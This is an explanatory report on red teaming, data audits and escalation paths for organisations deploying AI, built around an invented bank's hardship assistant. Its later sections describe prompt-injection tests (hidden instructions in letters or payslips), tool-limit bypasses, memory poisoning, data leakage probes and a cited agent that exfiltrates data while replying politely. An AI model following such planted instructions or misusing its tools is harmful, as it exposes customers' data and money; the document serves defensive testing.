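# Red teaming, data audits and escalation paths in organisations that deploy AI

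## What red teaming, data audits and escalation paths are

Red teaming, data audits and escalation paths help organisations that deploy AI find out whether a system follows their rules and get somebody to act when it does not. Red teaming is a planned attempt, by people or software, to make an AI system break stated rules so that its owners can fix the failures. A data audit is a documented check, against stated criteria, of the data a system learns from or looks up and the data its testers use. An escalation path is a written procedure for bringing a problem, within a set time, to a named person with the power to act on it.

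Red teams and data auditors produce findings, which are recorded failures or gaps that another person can reproduce, each with a severity and an owner. Systems already in use also produce incidents, in which the system caused harm or broke a rule, and near misses, in which harm nearly happened. Escalation paths exist because the tester or clerk who notices one of these problems usually has no power to switch the system off or pay for a repair.

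An organisation that builds a model or AI system is its provider, and one that uses it in its own work is its deployer. One company can be both. When they are separate, the system can change without the deployer's involvement. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, points out that providers keep altering models after release while deployers alter the documents and instructions around them. A regulator may therefore inspect one system and find a different one running a week later.

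### A bank's hardship assistant

Consider an invented bank whose customers write in when they fall behind on a loan. The bank has bought a language model from a provider and built a hardship assistant around it. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. It reads the customers' letters and looks up the bank's policy in a retrieval corpus, the store of documents that it searches when it answers a question. It proposes repayment plans, and it can waive fees of up to $200 without asking anyone. The bank has given it three rules:

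1. Treat groups of customers equally.
2. Never reveal another customer's data.
3. Pass anyone in distress to a person within an hour.

### What each practice can find

Suppose the bank tested the assistant on 1,000 old letters before launch. The bank's auditors could start by asking where the letters came from, who wrote them and what problems they describe. They might discover that nobody kept the letters written in Polish, or that last year's fee policy is still in the retrieval corpus beside this year's. These checks don't involve running the assistant, so they can't show what it does with a letter. Even if the set of letters is well balanced, the bank could still treat its customers unequally, because unequal treatment can also arise after the data is collected. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of image normalisation, a routine clean-up step that can suppress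 features that matter for certain groups.

Red teamers write their own letters, send them in and watch what happens. One letter might contain a prompt injection, which is text put in a system's input to make it follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a line in white type could tell the assistant to attach another customer's file. With an agent, testers have to check its actions as closely as its words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while sending data out through one of its tools, so a tester who reads only the reply would pass it.

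Researchers disagree about how much a red team's results can prove. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes researchers who drew on a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 to argue that red teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate" the harms AI does in human settings. It also cites the AI developer Anthropic's milder view that red teaming is a qualitative approach that can lead to automated, quantitative tests. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which proposes red teaming as a tool for company boards, acknowledges that a red-team finding does not establish compliance, safety or legality. If one letter gets the assistant to reveal a stranger's bank statement, and does so again when a colleague repeats the attempt, the red team has shown that the assistant can break the privacy rule. Fifty letters that fail prove much less, because a different letter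 might succeed.

People also disagree about how much red teaming should cover. In its playbook on AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes red teaming as adversarial testing under stress conditions, done by outside experts or by staff independent of the system's developers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats it as a specialised branch of cybersecurity testing that should also cover the ordinary software around the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta take the widest view in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). They think the field has fixed on flaws in models and forgotten that red teaming began as a way to question plans. Their red team would start work before anyone built the system. At the bank, it would ask whether a frightened customer's letter should go to a machine at all. That is a good question, but testers cannot answer it by attacking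 a finished system, so an organisation that calls both activities "red teaming" should say which it has done.

An escalation path is the route by which a problem somebody has already noticed reaches a person who must decide what to do about it. Suppose a red teamer finds that a letter hinting at suicide sat in the general queue overnight. Without a path, the red teamer emails a developer, who adds the problem to a long list. With one, the manager responsible for the assistant hears of the problem the same day and must repair the assistant, restrict it, switch it off, or accept the risk under their own name. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming without a process for tracking and fixing the problems it finds is "performative". The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists "Confirming Escalation Flow" as the fifth of fifteen steps, before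 the team writes any risk scenarios.

### Two meanings of "diverse"

A diverse data audit checks whether the data covers the range of people, languages and situations that the system will encounter. The phrase can also mean that the auditors themselves are diverse, ideally with varied backgrounds. An organisation can have either kind of diversity without the other. For example, a bank's auditors may come from varied backgrounds but check only letters written in English.

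Maghool and Ceravolo note that the choice of subgroups determines which differences become visible. Suppose the bank's 1,000 letters split evenly between men and women, and 200 come from customers over 65. Auditors who count by sex and by age separately would probably see no gap in coverage. But if women wrote only 15 of those 200 letters, older women account for 1.5% of the total, and the separate counts won't show it.

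*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues that reviews need independent experts and members of marginalised groups because individual technology workers cannot always spot the values they have built into a system. NIST asks for auditors who vary in discipline and experience as well as in demographics. It warns that an organisation's unstated incentives can cancel the benefits of this variety if senior leaders are not committed to them.

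*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on what ordinary users add to an audit. It reports three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine. The participants compared a simple keyword ranking with a more sophisticated neural one, and also saw a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. They described harms that audits based on output scores tend to miss, such as effects on what people come to believe. But they trusted the neural ranking, scrutinised it less and missed the manipulation. The group was small, recruited on a university campus and mostly under 35, so the workshops are weak evidence of how a broader public would do. At the bank, a panel of customers could likewise trust an assistant because it writes warm, fluent letters, and miss its problems, so the panel would need to work with technical testers.

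### Accountability and who holds it

Accountability means that someone answers to someone else for a stated duty. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens developed the idea for European Union officials. An actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For Bovens, the consequences only have to be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone but can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply pressure.

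Openness alone does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation discloses. The bank would be transparent if it posted its red-team report on the staff intranet. The head of hardship lending would be accountable if required to explain every open finding each month to a risk committee that can take the assistant out of service. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies the same model to record-keeping, where a log supports accountability when it helps someone give an account to a forum.

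The assistant itself answers to nobody. Algorithms are not moral or legal agents, as Raji and colleagues observe, so the duty falls on the organisations that design and deploy them. It then has to fall on particular people inside those organisations. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on the subject keep invoking human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. At the invented bank the answers might look like this:

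| Role | Who it is | Answers for | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that built the model | The model's documented behaviour, and notice of changes to it | The bank, under contract, and regulators |
| Deployer | The bank | Everything the assistant does to customers | Customers and regulators |
| System owner | The head of hardship lending | Daily running of the assistant and repair of its faults | Senior management and the risk committee |
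| Risk or compliance function | Staff outside the lending department | Challenging the owner's decisions and checking them against the rules | The chief risk officer and the board |
| Internal audit | A separate team of auditors | Checking whether the owner and the risk staff did their work | The board's audit committee |
| Board | The directors | How much risk the bank accepts, and whether the arrangement works | Shareholders and regulators |

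The system owner, the risk function and internal audit correspond to what many regulated firms call three lines of defence. Separating them stops people from controlling findings that would embarrass them. The head of hardship lending, for example, is a poor judge of how serious a fault is, because that person has targets to meet and has probably defended the assistant in meetings. NIST suggests that organisations manage testing separately from development, and notes that in some firms the testers report through the risk function or directly to executives. It also accepts that three separate teams may be impractical for a small organisation, which can instead give experts enough standing to challenge a design and get it changed.

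Stop authority is the right of a named person to pause or withdraw a system without further approval. NIST's playbook suggests that organisations record who will receive concerns about a system and whether those people can modify, limit or stop its use. If only the bank's full board can do so, and the board meets quarterly, a finding about customers in distress could wait three months for a decision.

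### Where the practices came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the red team to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces were its own forces and red pieces were the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) instead ties the colour to the Soviet Union, which red did represent in American war games during the Cold War. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency adopted the practice, having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Within a year, DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that date.

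Data audits have a shorter history. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that list an electronic component's operating characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet records how the data was collected, whether the work had an ethical review, and whether the data relates to people. In the same year Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published Gender Shades, an outside audit of commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Gender Shades found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues write that outside auditors can usually examine only a system's outputs, often after it has affected people, while companies guard the training data as a trade secret.

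Their own proposal in 2020 was an audit that employees carry out before launch, in five stages:

1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it must meet, and they assess its likely effects on people. They hardly touch the system itself.
2. Mapping. They record who is responsible for which part, interview the engineers, and begin a list of foreseeable failures in order of priority, a method they take from safety engineering.
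3. Artifact collection. They gather the documents that ought to exist, including datasheets and model cards, which state a model's intended uses and how it performs for different groups.
4. Testing. They try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, and write a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks.

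A data audit belongs mainly to the third stage and red teaming to the fourth. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Its smile detector is built on a real dataset that looks fairly balanced by gender, at 58.1% female, but 77.8% of the people in it are 45 or younger. Testing then shows that the detector works worse for some under-represented groups, and the auditors and engineers can decide to add data and make the smile trigger opt-in. A second imaginary client wants a tool to screen families for child abuse, and that audit may end with the project being cancelled.

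Both clients are hypothetical, so the paper offers a procedure but no evidence yet that it prevents harm. It argues from the record of aviation, medicine and finance, where auditing works alongside outside regulation. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They also leave each organisation to decide which of its systems deserve an audit.

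## Choosing the systems, the rules and the testers

Before an organisation can decide which of its AI systems to test, it needs a list of them. Compiling one takes some investigation, because staff sign up for tools on their own and suppliers add AI features to software the organisation already has. NIST prefers that the list include every system, or at a minimum the high-risk ones, and suggests making a named person or team responsible for it. The list should help answer questions about a single model, such as when it was last updated, and about all the organisation's models, such as how many people they affect.

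The invented bank's entry for its hardship assistant might record:

- the owner, who is the head of hardship lending, and a contact at the provider for urgent problems
- the model version, the bank's instructions to it, and the documents in the retrieval corpus
- the purpose, and the uses that the bank rules out, such as deciding on new loans
- the people it affects, who are borrowers in arrears, some of them in distress
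- the actions it can take without approval, such as waiving a fee of up to $200
- the date and result of the last test

### Ranking systems by possible harm

Few organisations can test every system equally thoroughly. NIST describes a typical way of ranking them, which is to multiply the impact of a harm by its likelihood. Suppose the bank scores both from 1 to 5. Its advert-writing tool often produces mildly misleading copy, so it gets 2 for impact and 4 for likelihood, a score of 8. The hardship assistant might leave a suicidal customer without help, which gets 5 for impact. The team thinks this would almost never happen and gives it 1 for likelihood, a score of 5. The bank would then test the advert writer first. But nobody has tested the assistant yet, so the 1 is a guess, and if it is too optimistic, the bank has given the system with the graver harm too low a priority.

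One way round this is to send a system for close review whenever it could cause certain kinds of harm, whatever its score. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes such a scheme. The company reviews a system as a "Sensitive Use" if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

1. Have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
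2. Cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might.
3. Restrict or undermine someone's human rights. Cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces, for instance, could restrict the right to assemble.

The hardship assistant plausibly meets the first two criteria, and one is enough.

US bank regulators use a different test for ranking models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) tells banks to consider a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank that used only this test could rank the hardship assistant near the bottom, since a $200 waiver barely affects the bank's accounts. The customer who gets no help may suffer far more than the bank, so the ranking should include harm to people outside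 the organisation.

### Microsoft's reviews as a worked case

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft completed more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day. To handle that volume, it has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns requirements to each case. A wrong answer could result in a risky product getting requirements that are too light, and the company says it has added quality checks on the sorting.

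More than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. One was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Its reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team to identify the main risks, including prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that manipulate a model into ignoring its restrictions). The product team built tests for those risks and made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft then released the agent to a limited programme in March 2026 and more widely in June.

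The central red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, so only a small share of the products under review can have had their own operation. Product teams and outside firms also test, but the ranking decides which systems the most skilled attackers examine.

Microsoft has also written its first chapter of rules for deploying AI applications that other companies built. A team must first check whether the intended use is restricted, which rules it out, or sensitive, which sends it to review. The team reads the developer's documentation and considers how the application might change people's jobs. It enters the intended uses and known limitations in a registry, then assesses the application's risks in its new setting. Finally, it records any remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. A small deployer could copy that last step with little effort, and a later reviewer would then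 be able to see who made the decision and question it.

All of this comes from Microsoft's own account. A count of reviews shows that the process is busy, but not how many releases the reviewers refused or whether customers came to less harm.

### Which laws and standards call for testing

The law requires some organisations to test, whatever their own ranking. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the Act's text as amended to 27 July 2026, providers must test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

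These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. A system already in service when the duties start will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a bank launched an assistant in 2027, it would not have to follow the testing rules until it significantly changed the design.

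The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the hardship assistant may be high-risk if it judges what a customer can afford before it proposes a plan. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that under draft Commission guidelines, one high-risk function makes a broad-purpose system high-risk as a whole. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The bank would also be the assistant's provider under the Act, because it built the assistant around a bought model and runs it under its own name, so the bank would have the duty to test it. An organisation that only deploys a system has lighter duties, which the European finance trade body AFME lists in *Targeted stakeholder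 consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* as correct use, human oversight, monitoring and sometimes informing the people affected.

Only one of the EU AI Act's testing duties names adversarial testing. *Article 55* imposes that duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities and reach could cause large-scale harm. A provider can test its model thoroughly and still know nothing about the bank's fee-waiver tool.

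Financial regulators disagree about whether to cover the newest systems. The US guidance, which replaced rules dating from 2011, leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators may still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general risk-management duties still apply to these tools, and that the regulators planned to ask for information about them. By contrast, the guidelines that Singapore's central bank issued in October 2026 cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's record of their progress, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft put testing among the life-cycle controls, as Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains,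 and those controls come into force last.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | Applies from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing | 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems | Testing before release against preset thresholds | 2 December 2027 | European Union |
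| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 | European Union |
| US model-risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Validation, usually before first use; generative and agentic AI excluded | 17 April 2026 | Federal Reserve |
| Singapore guidelines | All financial institutions | Oversight and risk management, then life-cycle controls | 7 October 2027, then 7 October 2028 | Digital Policy Alert |

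Two voluntary standards also matter, mainly because customers and regulators ask about them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends testing throughout a system's life, and a companion profile from July 2024 recommends red teaming for generative AI. NIST is now revising the framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including risk assessments and internal audits. Independent certifiers can check whether an organisation meets the standard. It doesn't prescribe red teaming, so a certificate shows that the bank has a management process but doesn't prove that the assistant passed any particular test.

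### Scope and rules of engagement

After choosing the hardship assistant, the bank has to specify which parts the testers may attack. If the scope covers only the model's replies, the testers will miss faults in the fee-waiver tool or in the handover to staff. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to find out whether the organisation trains its own model, adapts someone else's, or sends requests to a provider over an external connection. In the last case, the institute suggests also testing the points where data crosses that connection. The bank should also record which version of the model the testers attacked.

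An organisation should release a system only for the users and uses it has tested. In May 2026, for example, Microsoft opened Copilot Health, an assistant for medical questions, only to selected US users aged 18 and over, which matched the group in its user research. If the bank has tested only English letters, it can send Polish ones to staff until it has tested those too.

Rules of engagement are the written terms on which testers work. They protect customers from the test and protect testers from accusations of hacking. The bank's might read:

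- Testers use invented customers on a copy of the assistant, where fee waivers move no money.
- The provider has agreed to the test in writing, since its terms of use may forbid attacks on the model.
- Testers may hide instructions in letters. They may not deceive bank staff or attack other bank systems.
- A tester who reaches a real customer's data stops at once, copies nothing more and phones the named contact.
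- Testers save every letter, reply and tool action, and the bank deletes these records on an agreed date.
- Developers change nothing in the copy during the test.

Testing a copy of the system is safer than testing the live one, but copies tend to be tidier. If last year's fee policy is missing from the copy's retrieval corpus, testers can't discover that the live assistant still quotes it. Somebody should compare the copy with the live system before the test starts.

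### Turning a rule into a testable statement

The bank's first rule is to treat groups of customers equally. No tester can say whether the assistant has broken it, because two reasonable people could look at the same results and disagree. To make it testable, the bank has to settle what counts as treatment, which groups it will compare, which customers are alike enough for a fair comparison, and how large a difference it will accept. A testable version might be:

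> The share of English letters that receive a fee waiver is within 2 percentage points of the share of Polish letters that do, across 500 pairs in which both letters describe the same debt, income and hardship.

If the assistant waives the fee for 310 of the English letters and 285 of the Polish ones, the rates are 62% and 57%, and the assistant fails because of the 5-point gap. Software can help draft the tests. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns written descriptions of how a system should behave into tests. But someone at the bank still has to decide that a gap of 2 points is acceptable and 5 is not.

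A precise statement covers less than the rule it came from. This one leaves out age, sex and every language except two. It would also miss an unfair policy that applies in both languages. For example, if the bank demands a payslip before it waives a fee, self-employed customers will lose out, but every pair will still match. To catch that, the bank would have to compare decisions across its real customers, which for some groups means using sensitive data such as ethnicity. Since July 2026, EU law has allowed deployers to use such data exceptionally, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and under strict safeguards.

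The bank should decide which results will block the release before it sees any. Otherwise the head of hardship lending, with a launch date approaching, may look at a 5-point gap and find reasons why it is tolerable. The bar can differ from rule to rule:

| Rule | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|
| Treat groups equally | A gap of more than 2 points in the paired letters |
| Never reveal another customer's data | One disclosure that a second tester can reproduce |
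| Pass anyone in distress to a person within an hour | More than 3 late or missed letters out of 300, or any explicit mention of suicide missed |

These numbers are invented, and the bank would have to justify its own. The bar for distress is a probabilistic threshold of the kind Article 9 requires, because it limits how often the assistant may fail. Microsoft gives the example of a customer-service agent on its own website, where the teams running the agent halt deployment if it misses their quality bars. Strict bars can also cause false alarms. When Microsoft tightened an image generator's filter to protect children, it knowingly blocked some harmless pictures. If the bank makes its assistant quicker to suspect distress, staff will have to read more letters from people who are not in distress. The bank may still change a bar after the test, but the record should show who changed it and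 why.

### Who should do the testing

| Testers | Independence | Access | Cost | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Weak if they report to the system's owner, better in a separate team | Code, logs and colleagues | Salaries, so repeat tests are cheap | The bank's systems, and often its blind spots |
| Outside firms | Stronger, though the bank pays them and may or may not rehire them | Whatever the contract allows | A fee for each exercise | Attacks that worked elsewhere, but little about debt |
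| Subject experts, such as debt advisers | Depends on who employs them | Usually the finished assistant only | High for each hour, but a few hours may do | What harm looks like, such as a veiled mention of suicide |
| Ordinary users | Strong, unless they fear losing the bank's goodwill | What any customer sees | Low for each person, plus recruitment and support | The languages and muddles of real life |

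Each kind of tester has weaknesses, so large companies use a mix. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological and cyber weapons. For Copilot Health, it also brought in more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public. NIST's generative AI profile describes the public and experts as separate kinds of red teamer that an organisation can combine.

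The arrangement of owner, risk function and internal audit relies on separate reporting lines for independence. The Federal Reserve now gives reporting lines less weight, and tells banks that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review. It still wants reviewers to have enough independence to stay objective, as well as expertise and the standing to get things changed. Outside firms often lack that standing because they leave after delivering their report, so somebody inside the bank has to take responsibility for their findings.

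The OWASP security group that produced *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* publishes criteria for choosing outside red-team vendors. The bank might also ask for a sample finding with the client's name removed, and for the names of the people who would do the work, since a firm may send its best hackers to the sales meeting and other people to do the test. Internal staff can cheaply find and fix the assistant's obvious faults first, so that the outside firm, the debt advisers and some borrowers can spend their time on the harder ones.

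### Whether testers' backgrounds change the results

The evidence that people's backgrounds affect what they judge to be harmful is stronger than the evidence that they affect which failures people manage to provoke. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), an early source, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and asked many raters of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups whether the replies were safe. In one part, 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations. In another, 173 raters from the US and India together judged 990 conversations. Most earlier safety datasets kept only a few ratings per item and merged them into one answer.

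Merging ratings can hide one group's disagreement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot's reply insults a group that includes 23 of the 123 raters. Twenty of those 23 call the reply unsafe, as do 30 of the other 100 raters. Only 41% of all raters (50 of 123) call it unsafe, so a majority vote marks it as safe even though 87% of the raters in the insulted group disagree.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to red teaming in *STAR* (2024). Their 225 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues, following instructions that specified, for example, which rule to attack and which demographic group to target. Raters then judged whether the model had broken the rule. Raters from the targeted group were more sensitive to violations than other raters. When raters disagreed, the researchers had another person weigh their reasons instead of averaging the scores.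 The study supports having members of a group judge attacks on that group. It doesn't show that a more varied team will discover more kinds of failure, because the red teamers were following instructions about where to look.

Singapore's red-teaming challenge of November 2024 came closer to testing discovery. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes how over 50 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries attacked four language models: Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. They looked for cultural stereotypes in their own region's languages and compared the results with those in English. Few monolingual English speakers could have done this work, which is a good practical reason to recruit participants like these. But the challenge can't separate the effect of language from that of cultural background,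 because the two changed together and no team of outsiders attacked the same models in the same languages. A failure in Thai might therefore reflect weak safeguards in Thai that any fluent speaker would have found.

MDDI also reported a joint exercise with Japan and other countries that tested safeguards in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, across five kinds of harm. Testing the same harms in every language can show which languages have weaker safeguards, but local testers are more likely to think of harms that a preset list omits.

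More recently, researchers have tested whether software can imitate some of this variety. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), Deng, Kim and colleagues had an automated red-teaming system write attacks from the viewpoints of invented people, some of them security experts and some ordinary users. Attack success rates rose by up to 144% over an existing automated method, which suggests that changing the viewpoint leads to different and sometimes better attacks. But a model playing a Polish pensioner can draw only on what its training data contained about Polish pensioners, and, unlike a human tester, it can't report that a reply made it feel ashamed.

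The bank has a strong case for including Polish speakers and people who have been in debt among its testers, as much for their knowledge as for their demographic background. A Polish-speaking banker who has never missed a payment may write unconvincing hardship letters. The bank should also keep its technical testers, because the ordinary users in Rezk and colleagues' workshops failed to notice a manipulated search ranking.

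### Testers' exposure to distressing material

To test how an assistant responds to letters about suicide, red teamers have to write the letters and read the replies. Content moderators also see disturbing material, but red teamers have to produce it, sometimes by playing an abuser or a person in crisis for hours. *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats this as a workplace safety problem and looks for remedies in other jobs with similar strains, including acting, therapy and conflict photography. Actors, for instance, have routines for stepping out of a role after a performance.

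*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, describes some precautions for the crowd workers who made the study's 38,961 attacks. The researchers warned workers about the content beforehand and encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance. They also paid some workers for their time instead of setting a quota. Payment by results would reward a tester for continuing with a topic that upsets them.

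If members of a group are the best judges of attacks on that group, an organisation has a reason to give them the material most likely to hurt them. The bank would want borrowers who have been through a debt crisis to help test how the assistant handles one, and some of them may have been suicidal themselves. The bank could let them review the assistant's replies without writing the worst letters, and let anyone drop a topic without giving a reason or losing pay. A counsellor should be available during the test and for some weeks afterwards, including to people from outside firms, whose contracts often don't cover counselling.

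## Running a red-team exercise step by step

Once the bank has chosen its testers and agreed the rules of engagement, it can run the exercise. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when OWASP published a draft for comment. The October version has the same eight phases, though details may have changed.

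Suppose the bank allows seven weeks, including time for repairs:

| Phase | Working days | What the team records | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 1–4 | Scope, testers' instructions, conditions for stopping | The head of hardship lending, the risk function and the provider |
| 2. Reconnaissance | 5 | What an outsider can learn about the assistant | The red team |
| 3. Attack surface mapping | 6–7 | Every input, tool and permission, with tests for each | The red team, and developers who check the map |
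| 4. Exploitation | 8–14 | Every letter, reply and tool action, including failed attacks | The red team and the bank's security staff |
| 5. Persistence | 15–16 | Effects that outlast a conversation | The red team and the bank's security staff |
| 6. Impact assessment | 17 | The customers, data and money a real attacker could have reached | The red team and the risk function |
| 7. Reporting | 18–20 | Findings, and parts left untested | The head of hardship lending, the risk function and, in summary, senior management |
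| 8. Remediation | 21–35 | Each repair and the result of its retest | The risk committee and internal audit |

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide groups its fifteen steps into planning, attacking and reporting. It has no separate phase for reconnaissance or persistence, but it gives more detail on who writes each report.

### Planning, reconnaissance and mapping

During planning, the team decides what would make it stop the exercise and what it will do if a real attack arrives partway through, as the Japanese guide advises. The guide also advises passing on urgent flaws immediately instead of waiting for the report. If a tester at the bank gets hold of another customer's file on day 9, the team should tell the head of hardship lending that day.

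The team also writes the testers' instructions, which can affect what the testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) simulated about 22,500 attacks, using the same attacking software each time and changing only its instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the harm, and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions formally defined the harm, and 18.7% when they left it undefined. The examples and definitions came from five real templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of these gaps. Human testers might also respond to the instructions differently from the software.

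The instructions should stay with the results. If the bank's instructions mention only privacy, a report with no findings about distressed customers is very little evidence of how the assistant treats them.

On day 5 the testers approach the assistant as strangers would. They might guess which model it uses from the way it refuses requests. In the Japanese guide, testers instead ask for system diagrams, the organisation's instructions to the model and details of its filters. Having this information saves time, but testing without it shows what an outsider could manage. The bank can get both benefits by letting the testers work without the information for a day before handing it over. It probably can't show them the model's internals, which the provider keeps private.

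Next the testers map every route by which text reaches the assistant, including letters, attachments, policy documents and the results its tools return. Under the Japanese guide, they write a risk scenario describing the possible harm from each serious risk, then an attack scenario describing how somebody could cause it. If they decide not to run a dangerous scenario for legal or ethical reasons, they still include it in the report.

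Before attacking, testers should check that the safeguards work on ordinary letters. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* explains that without this check, nobody can tell whether a safeguard failed under attack or never worked.

### Why the team tests the whole application

The provider has probably tested its model, but the bank has connected that model to customers' files and a tool that gives away money. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write in *How Google Does It* that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only after a company builds a model into a product and lets it act. Fabian directs red teaming at Google, so this is an experienced practitioner's judgement, but the article gives no counts.

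The retrieval corpus needs its own test, because the search can fail before the model writes anything. Testers can search with one customer's access rights and check whether the search returns another customer's documents. The OWASP AI Exchange counts this as a failure even if the model leaves the documents out of its reply, since the data has already gone where it should not. Testers can also delete last year's fee policy and check whether the assistant still finds an old copy.

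Tools and permissions need a test that bypasses the model. A tester can send a request for a $2,000 waiver directly to the fee-waiver tool. If the tool accepts it, the $200 limit exists only in the bank's instructions to the model, and anyone who persuades the model to ignore them can get a larger waiver.

The hand-over to staff is also part of the application. The assistant might correctly flag a letter about suicide but send it to an inbox that nobody opens at weekends. The testers could tell staff that test letters will arrive that month, without saying when, then send such a letter on a Friday evening and time the response. They should also check whether staff start approving requests without reading them when there are many requests or when they are marked urgent.

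### The main classes of test

To test for prompt injection, a tester hides an instruction in a document that the assistant will read, such as a payslip attached to a letter. The document should go through the bank's real upload process, because pasting the text into the conversation would skip the filters. The tester first checks whether the hidden text reaches the model, and then whether the model follows it. If the text never arrives, the model hasn't been tested. The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends planting instructions in documents that the search ranks low, since these sometimes reach the model too.

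To test for misuse of tools, testers try to get the assistant to take an action that its rules forbid, or to take permitted actions in a harmful order or number. For example, it might grant ten separate $200 waivers, each within the limit. If the assistant must check a customer's identity before it opens a file, testers can confirm that it did so only by checking the log of its actions.

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and a false entry in those notes can do harm in later conversations. A tester might write that the bank has already agreed to waive all future fees, start a new conversation the next day, and see whether the assistant treats this as fact. OWASP gives such effects their own phase, called persistence. Testers should clear the notes between tests so that one test doesn't affect the next. They should also try long exchanges, because an assistant that refuses a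 request in the first message may agree to it by the tenth.

Testers can make data leakage easier to detect by giving each invented customer a few details that appear nowhere else, such as an odd street name, and having software search every reply and tool action for those details. They then ask for the details in various ways, perhaps writing as a customer's spouse or debt adviser.

To test for unequal treatment, the testers use matched customers, as in the bank's pairs of English and Polish letters. They send both letters from accounts with identical records and compare the fee waived, the length of the repayment plan and the wording of the replies. A translator should check that neither letter sounds more desperate than the other. Otherwise the testers may mistake the effect of a difference in tone for unequal treatment.

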